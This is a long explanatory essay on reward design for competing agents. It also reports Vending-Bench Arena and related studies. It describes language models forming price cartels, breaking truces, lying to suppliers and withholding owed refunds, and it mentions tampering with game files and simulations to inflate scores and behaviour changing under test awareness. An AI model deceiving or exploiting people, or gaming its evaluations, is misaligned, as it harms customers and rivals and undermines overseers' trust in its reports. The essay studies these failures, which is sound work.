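In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) tried weights of 0 (selfish) and 0.5 (caring) in a version of DeepMind's apple game. They then blended the two policies in different proportions and played the blends against one another. Pairs closer to the caring policy earned more in total, but against any given opponent, an agent earned more apples if its own blend was more selfish. The weight changed what the agents learned, but the game remained a prisoner's dilemma in which a caring agent could lose out to a selfish one.

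### Envy and guilt

A fixed weight treats a rival who is far ahead the same as one who is far behind. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a preference that distinguishes the two, taken from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With N players, agent i trains on

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

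where each sum runs over the other players j. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead, and the second how far they are behind. Hughes and colleagues describe the two terms loosely as envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose an agent with both terms has 10 apples and the other four players have 14, 10, 10 and 6. It loses 5 for the player who is four ahead and 0.05 for the one who is four behind, which leaves 4.95. (Players rarely pick apples on the same step, so the agents compared running totals in which older rewards gradually faded.)

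With two players the formula reduces to something familiar. When the agent is ahead, guilt works like a positive weight on the rival's reward, of β/(1 − β), or about 0.05 here. When the agent is behind, envy gives

U = (1 + α) × own reward − α × rival's reward

which is close to a margin reward. At α = 5, taking an apple away from the leader is worth five sixths as much as picking one.

An envious agent can therefore have a reason to do harm when a selfish agent has none. Hughes and colleagues tested this by putting two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the remaining apples from the richer agent's room, but it gained no apples by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button, while selfish agents had no use for it. In a similar test, guilty agents pressed a button that gave their own apples away.

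The main experiments used five players and two games. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. In Cleanup, a river slowly fills with waste, and apples in a nearby orchard stop growing if the river gets too dirty. An agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river, but everyone benefits, including the agents that stayed to pick apples.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Failed to keep the river clean | Picked too many apples |
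| Guilty | Two of the five cleaned consistently, and the group's harvest was large | Did slightly better than selfish agents |
| Envious | Did no better than selfish agents | Did much better, even with only one envious agent in five |

Guilt worked in Cleanup because cleaning the river gives the other players more apples, which is the quickest way for a guilty agent to stop being ahead. In Harvest an agent has to leave some apples unpicked, and the guilt term was too noisy for it to learn which ones. When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that these terms help by immediately penalising behaviour whose real damage comes much later.

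Guilty agents were easy to exploit, and guilt worked in the game Cleanup only if most players had it. This is a serious drawback for a designer who controls just one player.

### Punishing with the harmful beam

Envy helped in Harvest because agents could fine each other with the beam. In these games, a hit takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, but does not remove the target from play. A single envious agent fined those who picked too many apples, so the apples lasted. Each fine harmed its target, and Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost huge amounts to fines while cooperating this way.

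A designer who penalises every shot, or blocks shots with a shield, might therefore remove what keeps the apples growing. Hughes and colleagues did not report a version without the beam, so their experiment doesn't show whether this would happen. The best evidence is still Perolat and colleagues' game, in which disabling a beam that removed players often left the field bare. A rule could let agents fine only a player who has just stripped a patch, but then someone has to define the offence, which a social preference was supposed to make unnecessary.

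Agents can learn to shoot each other less without learning to share. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained selfish agents in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches. At first, the agents fined each other so often that their returns were negative. They soon learned to stop, and their returns improved. An aggression measure based on shots would therefore rate them as peaceful after training, even though they still stripped patches bare in Harvest and neglected the river in Cleanup.

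### Groups of altruists

McKee and colleagues' main subject was a preference that psychologists call social value orientation. It describes how a person would like rewards to be divided, as an angle:

angle = arctan (average reward of the others ÷ own reward)

If an agent and the others all receive 3, the angle is 45 degrees. If the agent receives 1 and the others average 3, it is about 72. Each agent has a target angle and trains on

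own reward − k × |target angle − actual angle|

where k sets how much the target matters. A target of 0 degrees describes a selfish agent, 45 one that wants equal shares, and 90 an altruist that wants the others to receive everything. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) also lists a competitive orientation, which aims for the largest difference between one's own result and other people's. That is a margin reward under another name, so "social" preferences are not necessarily kind ones.

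McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played in each game. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. Equality in the table runs from 0, when one agent receives everything, to 1, when all receive the same:

| Population | Patches: total return | Patches: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
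|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists produced a lot but shared it very unequally. Although each wanted the others to have the apples, some still had to pick them, so a few specialised in collecting the rewards while most worked for the group. The mixed populations with an average of 75 degrees avoided this, and in Cleanup they earned more than three times as much as the altruists.

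McKee and colleagues credit the diversity of the mixed populations. Their comparison does not fully support this, because they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75 degrees. The benefit may have come more from stopping short of complete altruism than from diversity. At 45 degrees, where they trained both mixed and uniform populations, the mixed ones did only slightly better, and in the patch game the gap was smaller than the usual spread between mixed populations.

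A preference for equal shares also did very little in Cleanup. The angle is the same whether everyone receives ten apples or one, so an agent can meet a target of 45 degrees in a group where nobody cleans and everyone gets equally few apples. The agent's only incentive to collect more is then its own reward.

### Leaving others able to act

An agent can also damage a rival's prospects without lowering its reward at that moment, for instance by walking off with a tool that the rival will need later. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term for what others can expect to earn after the agent has finished. On its last step, the agent receives

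α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × V(s′)

where V(s′) is the other player's expected return from the situation the agent leaves behind. If the agent does not know who will come next or what they will want, it averages over several possibilities. The weights α₁ and α₂, which the researchers call caring coefficients, set how much the agent counts for itself and how much others count. In tests in a small grid world with tools and a shared key, changing these weights moved the agent's behaviour from selfish to selfless.

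This formula rewards help as well as discouraging harm. A second version counts only harm, by replacing V(s′) with

min { V(s′), V(s₀) }

where s₀ is the situation at the start. Suppose a rival in the apple field can expect 20 apples at the start and 15.6 just after a tag. An agent that finishes at that point gets 4.4 less for the rival's prospects, before the weights. If it had instead improved the rival's prospects to 25, the minimum would still be 20 and the agent would gain nothing. This comes close to the definition of harm used here, except that it compares the rival's prospects with the start of the game and not with what would have happened had the agent left the rival alone. A rival that ruins its own chances would therefore also cost the agent reward.

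Both versions have loopholes. An agent might delay finishing to postpone a bad final reward, although Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if every step carries a penalty and it does not discount the future. Under the harm-only version, it might also do damage and then just enough good to offset it.

The larger difficulty is that the agent needs an estimate of what the others want, and the method assumes that they follow fixed policies. The agents in Hughes and colleagues' work also need information about each other, so each one sees a running record of everyone's rewards. A simulation can supply these numbers when all the players are programs, but a human opponent has no predefined reward function.

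### Restraint towards an opponent that learns

An agent can also learn restraint without caring about its rival, if it takes into account how the rival will respond. Ordinary learners miss the fact that their own shooting may teach the opponent to shoot. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed the learning rule to include this. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the settings of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise

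V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

while an agent using the new method, LOLA, adjusts θ₁ to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the change the opponent is about to make to raise its own return V₂. That change depends partly on how the first agent plays, so the first agent can influence what its opponent learns.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that firing a little more often gains an agent 3 apples per episode against its current rival. After the rival's next update, the rival also fires more often, and the agent loses 5 apples per episode as a result. An ordinary learner learns to fire more because it counts only the gain, while a LOLA agent counts both effects and learns to fire less.

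Foerster and colleagues tested the method on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. Pairs of LOLA agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes each agent as very likely to cooperate if the other had cooperated and to defect if it had defected. Neither agent's reward included the other's, so each cooperated because doing so increased its own reward. In matching pennies, a repeated zero-sum game, LOLA agents settled on the standard equilibrium, since they had nothing to gain by cooperating.

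LOLA looks only one update ahead and assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it could steer the other without having to adapt in return. The original version of LOLA also needs access to the opponent's settings, though Foerster and colleagues show that an agent can estimate them from the opponent's behaviour.

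The agents that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained in the apple game had a simpler form of reciprocity, built in by the designers. A separate network estimated how cooperative the opponent was, mainly from how often it fired. The agent then blended the selfish and caring policies to be slightly more cooperative than the opponent. Two such agents reached full cooperation even when both started out selfish. Against an opponent that kept switching between the two policies, the agent collected more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair collected more than they would have if the agent had always defected. This overcomes much of a caring agent's weakness, but the agent needs several episodes to detect a switch and loses apples in the meantime.

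### Extortion

An agent that can influence what its opponent learns can also exploit that opponent. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to adjust an agent's policy after each match to raise the agent's return over a series of 100 matches. They then had the agent play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an ordinary learner for 50 matches. At first, each cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end, the ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the agent in only 16.4 per cent.

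To find out how the agent achieved this, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with its final policy fixed from the start. The ordinary learner then cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. So the final policy was not enough to produce the cooperation, and the agent had to change its policy as its opponent learned.

Against a copy of itself, the same agent cooperated in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. Lee and colleagues had directly encouraged this apparent restraint during training. In matches between copies, they credited each copy with the average of both returns, so the other's return counted as much as its own. In the Coin Game, a grid game with a similar dilemma, the method produced an agent that behaved like an ordinary learner and did not shape its opponent.

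Extortion can nevertheless lead to cooperation if both players attempt it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, demonstrated this in three steps, using agents that remember the whole of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. They trained an agent against a wide range of simple, fixed strategies. It learned to work out which kind of opponent it faced and to switch to the best reply during the game.
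2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, using its readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both became more cooperative within games and over the course of training.

The researchers did not need to arrange these steps by hand. Agents that played half their games against fixed strategies and half against another learner ended up cooperating. They ended in mutual defection if they trained only against another learner, or if the researchers told them at the start who the opponent was. An agent that knows its opponent has no need to adapt during the game, so an extorter has no adaptation to exploit.

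Whether extortion counts as harm depends on the default, as it did with Alice's golf clubs. A player that gives in may still do better than under mutual defection, but it does worse than against a fair partner. The restraint at the end of Weis and colleagues' experiment seems to depend on what the opponent can do. An agent of this kind has no reason to hold back against a rival that cannot learn or retaliate, such as the frozen runner that Gleave and colleagues' adversary made fall over. The experiment also covers only a game with two moves, "cooperate" and "defect". In Gathering, an agent would have to discover what counts as cooperation before it could extort it from another player.

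### Showing a language model how everyone fares

Designers can also supply information about other players without making it part of the reward, as Gallego did when language models wrote programs for the apple game. There, showing the models social measures such as equality alongside the average reward hardly changed the harvests, but in Cleanup it did:

| Model | Group reward per step, average reward only | Group reward per step, with social measures | Equality, average reward only | Equality, with social measures |
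|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |

(Equality can fall below zero here because cleaning costs a point, so some players finish with a negative total.)

Gallego's explanation is that the average reward alone does not show what went wrong. It is low if too few players clean, because apples stop growing, and also if too many clean, because they lose reward on cleaning the orchard doesn't need. The social measures differ between the two cases, since the harvest dwindles early with too few cleaners, while with too many the cleaners end up with much less reward than the pickers. Models that saw these measures wrote programs that sent more players to the river as it got dirtier, while the other models' programs fixed the number of cleaners in advance. However, each kind had only three runs, and Gemini's best run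 without the measures beat its worst run with them.

The result provides little evidence about concern for rivals. All ten players ran the same program, and the average reward already counts each of them equally, so the model had no opponent to exploit. The measures helped the model diagnose a poor program, which is useful to a designer whatever the agents prefer.

Such measures can also be manipulated. In a separate test, Gallego instructed another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for ways to cheat, and it found five ways to tamper with the simulation directly. Some of these attacks multiplied the reward by as much as 59 and also improved the social measures.

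## Do language models that know what harm is still harm their rivals?

Training gave DeepMind's apple-gathering agents no reason to form a concept of aggression. Large language models, by contrast, learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, including laws, rule books and arguments about right and wrong. Their developers then train them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Such a model can explain why competing shopkeepers may not agree on prices, so ignorance of the rule would not explain why it fixed prices with a competitor.

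The apple-gathering agents learned to shoot over thousands of episodes in which shooting brought them more apples. A language model has usually finished training before it is given a game and told to win or to make money. The game's score doesn't change its network, so its behavior must come from the instruction and from habits formed in its earlier training. An outsider can rarely separate their effects.

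### Vending machines side by side

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the start-up Andon Labs, tests how well AI agents manage long tasks. A language model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. The model looks for suppliers, orders goods by e-mail, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the game ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

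Unlike the single-player version, Vending-Bench Arena puts several models at the same location, each with its own machine and score. They can e-mail each other and trade. In the July 2026 games, according to Inc. Russia, the players knew that they were writing to other AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. They could also report each other to management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

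The instructions strongly emphasize profit. The single-player prompt tells the model that the company will judge it solely on its bank balance at the end of the year. Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a reposted news report, notes that the model was also told to do whatever it takes. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on the tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an Arena prompt that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

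A model told to maximize its bank balance has an own-score objective, so harming a rival helps only if it brings in more money. A threat to shut down whichever model earns least adds something closer to a win-only objective, because a model can then avoid shutdown by making a rival earn less than it does. The model isn't trained on either objective, but if it follows its instructions closely, it has the same incentives as an agent that was.

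### Cartels and broken truces

Anthropic's models, which all carry the name Claude, account for most of the misconduct that Andon Labs has described. The main Arena games of 2026 went as follows:

| Month of report | Players | Conduct towards rivals |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and others | Opus organised a price cartel and misled its competitors |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
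| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable proposed every cartel, Opus accepted, GPT-5.5 refused |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | All three made price agreements and broke some |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | No cartels, though Grok lied to rivals |

Opus 4.6 raised the price of bottled water to $3 through its cartel and congratulated itself on the result. Futurism reports that it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied doing so. When a rival run by an OpenAI model was short of Kit Kats, Opus raised its own Kit Kat price by 75 per cent.

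These acts differ in whom they hurt. A cartel benefits the rivals who join it, while its customers pay higher prices. Sending a rival to an expensive supplier harms the rival, because it would have paid less if Opus had not written to it. Offering a rival overpriced Kit Kats is more like Alice not giving Bob the golf clubs. A rival that declines the offer is no worse off than if Opus had never made it. The high price therefore exploits the rival's trouble without causing it, though most people would still think it mean.

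The July games contain the clearest case of harm to a rival. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink for less than $2.15, when each bottle cost them $1.50. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus matched the lower price. Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement, which Sol had broken first.

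One cent matters this much because customers in the Arena nearly always buy the cheapest drink. Suppose, for illustration, that they buy 30 bottles a day and that machines with equal prices share the trade equally:

| Prices | Daily profit of the player that cuts first | Daily profit of each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| One charges $2.14, two charge $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
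| All charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |

A seller that breaks the truce earns an extra $12.70 on the first day. If the others match its price and no one cuts further, it loses only ten cents a day afterwards and stays ahead for 127 days. If the cut starts a price war that drives everyone's profit to zero, the gain is gone in two days. The decision therefore depends on what the rivals will do next, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

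Nearly all of the cheat's gain comes from its rivals, who together lose $13.00. An agent whose reward included its rivals' profits would need to weight them at about 0.98 to keep this truce. The act is foul play because it breaks a promise. A shop that charges a cent less than its neighbours without having promised otherwise is competing in the ordinary way, and customers benefit.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, against two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many agreements each model made, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break. But Inc. Russia also describes Opus agreeing on minimum prices while planning to undercut them on its most profitable goods. Opus sold stock to competitors at a discount on condition that they charge the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war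 if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although its task was to run one.

### Knowing that it is wrong

Claude Fable 5 is the best evidence that a model can recognize an offence and commit it anyway. In one game it ruled out price-fixing with competitors as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price-fixing agreement to Owen, a competitor it was in a price war with. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes its reasoning that such a deal could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability", and that at worst Owen would ignore the proposal. In two other passages it called a plan collusion and went ahead both times.

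Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning focused more on the risk of getting caught. The Arena gave players a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it for collusion. It concluded that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices, agreed to the deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. On another occasion it described collusion as "risky and probably against the rules" and declined. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given a different reason for staying honest: "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion."

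Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) interprets this as a change in motive, from ethics to fear of the consequences. The two models may behave identically while someone is watching, but a model that refrains from colluding because of the risk should collude when the risk disappears. This evidence needs caution, because a model's written reasoning is itself generated text and may not accurately record how the network reached its decision. Games that varied only the chance of a report would better establish the difference in motive.

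Fable 5 would lie to suppliers and collude, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much damage it does. Another possibility is that the model readily recognises insurance fraud as a crime because so many texts describe it as one, whereas a friendly e-mail about prices looks like ordinary business. The examples quoted so far don't distinguish between these explanations.

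Fable 5 labelled price-fixing as wrong in plain English and then did it anyway. Adding a concept of harm to an agent is evidently not enough to make the agent avoid harm, because the concept also has to affect what the agent decides to do.

### Refunds and invented prices

Customers suffered as well as competitors. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. At the end of its year, it praised its own strategy of "refund avoidance" for saving hundreds of dollars. That is little money for a broken promise to each customer. Opus 4.6 finished its single-player years with an average of about $8,017, so even a saving of $400 would have been only 5 per cent of the total.

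Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods and paid none. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Opus 5 never lied to customers outright, but it deliberately ignored requests from people who were owed a refund.

In the September games, the misconduct shifted towards suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This precaution is sensible because models often misremember prices.

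All three models lied by this standard. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid one supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old prices. It also claimed to have bought from the old supplier for months, when it had been about three weeks. In another run it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for and been refused. The competing supplier matched the invented price.

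xAI's Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to lower its price from $2.55 to $2.45 and, two steps later, told another that it was already paying $2.45. It also recorded a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

Several of these lies come from single-player runs. A model with no competitors still invented a rival supplier's prices to get a better deal, so this kind of deceit doesn't require competition. An instruction to maximise profit seems to be enough, at least for some models.

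### Did the misconduct pay?

Press reports have made this question harder to answer by mixing up the two versions of the test. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five single-player runs, in which it had no rivals, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives that figure as its average balance in a year of competitive operation and says it got there partly by breaking agreements with rivals. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising another outlet's report, Opus 5 came second in the July Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

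| Model | Average balance playing alone | Average or reported balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 (July) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 (July) |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 (September) |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 (September) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 (September) |

Every model in the table made less in the Arena than alone, as expected when several machines share the same customers. The July Arena figures cannot be compared with the September ones because the opponents changed.

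Opus 5 broke far more truces than Sol and did not win. The September players formed no cartels, and all of them finished with more money than the July winner reportedly did, so a model did not have to collude to do well. This doesn't prove that collusion loses money, since the newer models may just be better at running a business.

Models did not have to lie to win. GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' single-player ranking in September with $15,515, and the company had never caught it lying. GPT-5.5 cited real prices to suppliers and still won its Arena games against Opus 4.7, though its part in some price cartels mildly concerned the researchers.

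Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and earned much less, but its honesty had little to do with its lower earnings. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless membership, and it often left its machine mostly empty. Its results improved considerably when the researchers reduced how much it reasoned before acting. They suspect that long reasoning had been filling up its memory.

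A model that withholds a $3.50 refund would give up very little by paying it. That makes the behaviour more troubling, since no hard trade-off excuses it, but it also gives more reason for hope, because a developer could remove the behaviour without losing much performance.

### When winning is what the training rewards

The models in the Arena followed an instruction. In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University instead trained language models on the results of a competition, which is closer to the situation of the apple-gatherers. The title refers to a god to whom people sacrificed what they valued in exchange for success.

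The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for political candidates and posts for social media. Another language model, acting as the audience, compared competing texts and picked a winner. El and Zou then trained the writing models further on the winning texts. As in the apple field, this training makes the models more likely to repeat whatever helped them win, including false claims.

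| Contest | What the trained models gained | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The harms grew by a larger percentage than the gains in every contest. The percentages are relative to the starting level, so an increase of 188.6 per cent means nearly three times as much disinformation as before, which could still be a small share of all posts. The models had instructions to remain truthful throughout, but these were evidently too weak to counteract training that favoured whatever the audience liked.

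The audience suffered here. A rival salesman lost a sale, but he would also have lost it to an equally persuasive honest pitch, while the customer ended up believing something false. A reward for beating a competitor can therefore mostly harm people who are not competing, as the price cartels did. El and Zou's audience was simulated too, and real buyers might notice more of the lies or punish them later.

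*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) placed language models in a debate that only one of them could win, instead of having them work out an answer together. The models became more hostile to each other, their discussions drifted off topic, and the group did worse at its task. Nobody had trained the models to win the debate, so changing the stated stakes was enough to cause this behavior.

In 2025, Palisade Research found that some language models, told to beat a strong chess program, tampered with the files that stored the game instead of trying to win on the board.

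### Few games, and players who know it is a game

The Arena results come from very few games. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its series, but the series had only five runs. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents roughly six times as many e-mails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its e-mails that tried to coordinate prices was also more than double.

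The September result has the same weakness. A group that colluded in half of its games would have a one-in-sixteen chance of playing four without a cartel. The change in Claude is more convincing because Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Because these refusals came from only four games, they are not independent tests, but they are better evidence than four games in which collusion never came up.

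A cartel also needs at least two players. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations from Fable 5, so its conduct depended partly on Fable 5 being in the game. A fair comparison of two models would require testing each against the same opponents. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers see the test more as a source of individual observations than as a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

The models' misconduct may partly reflect their instruction to do whatever it takes. A person given that instruction in a board game could reasonably bluff and betray, and nobody would call it a character defect. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra behaved much better in Vending-Bench under the same kind of instruction, so it encourages ruthlessness without making it inevitable. A company deploying an agent would presumably ask for profit within the law, and how much of the misconduct would remain under that prompt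 is a separate question.

The objection I find hardest to dismiss would be familiar to any poker player: nobody in the simulation is real.

Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If a model believes that, withholding the money deceives no one from its point of view, and the test measures how it plays games.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, does not think this invalidates the results. According to Inc. Russia, he answered that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do. A model that manages a real business by e-mail sees much the same text as one in the simulation, so it could mistake real customers for invented ones. Such a mistake would matter in settings like Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models compete for profit with real online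 businesses.

Awareness of a test can also make a model more careful. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, such as that every product has a reference price. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed small orders, paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods and finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. These were single-player runs, so they don't show how Fable 5.2 would treat a competitor.

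*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a different kind of task, one that tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

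Anthropic measures how often its models recognise a test, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how this changes their behaviour. In its audit, 43 per cent of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent from Opus 5 showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. Without knowing the direction of the effect, we can't tell whether the Arena makes these models look better or worse than they are.

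### What made the models behave better

Changing the model has made the most visible difference so far, but progress has been uneven. Opus 4.8 stopped the deception seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but some of it returned in Fable 5, and Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game. Opus 5.5 did not collude but still lied to suppliers. OpenAI's models became less honest between GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, and GPT-6 Sol, which did. Andon Labs sees only the finished models, so it cannot tell which change in training was responsible.

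General measures of honesty may not predict how a model behaves in a contest. TechFeed notes that Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models only days before the reports that the model had broken truces. Both findings could be correct if the model is honest in most conversations but much less honest when an instruction rewards lying.

A credible threat of punishment should help with models that weigh the risk of getting caught, as Opus 4.8 seemed to. There was no such threat in the July Arena, because its management ignored every complaint. In the example with 30 bottles a day, breaking the truce earned the cheat an extra $12.70 on the first day. To deter that, a fine would have to exceed $12.70 if management punished every breach, or $50.80 if it punished one in four. As with the penalty on tagging, a model could still learn which breaches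 go unpunished. Enforcing price agreements would also protect the cartel at the customers' expense, so management would do better to punish models for making them.

The judges' criteria also matter. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, the models attacked each other less when a judge gave them objective feedback about the task. With such feedback, a competitor gains more from giving a better answer than from disparaging someone else's. El and Zou's audience instead rewarded whichever text it found most appealing, and an instruction to stay truthful did not make up for that.
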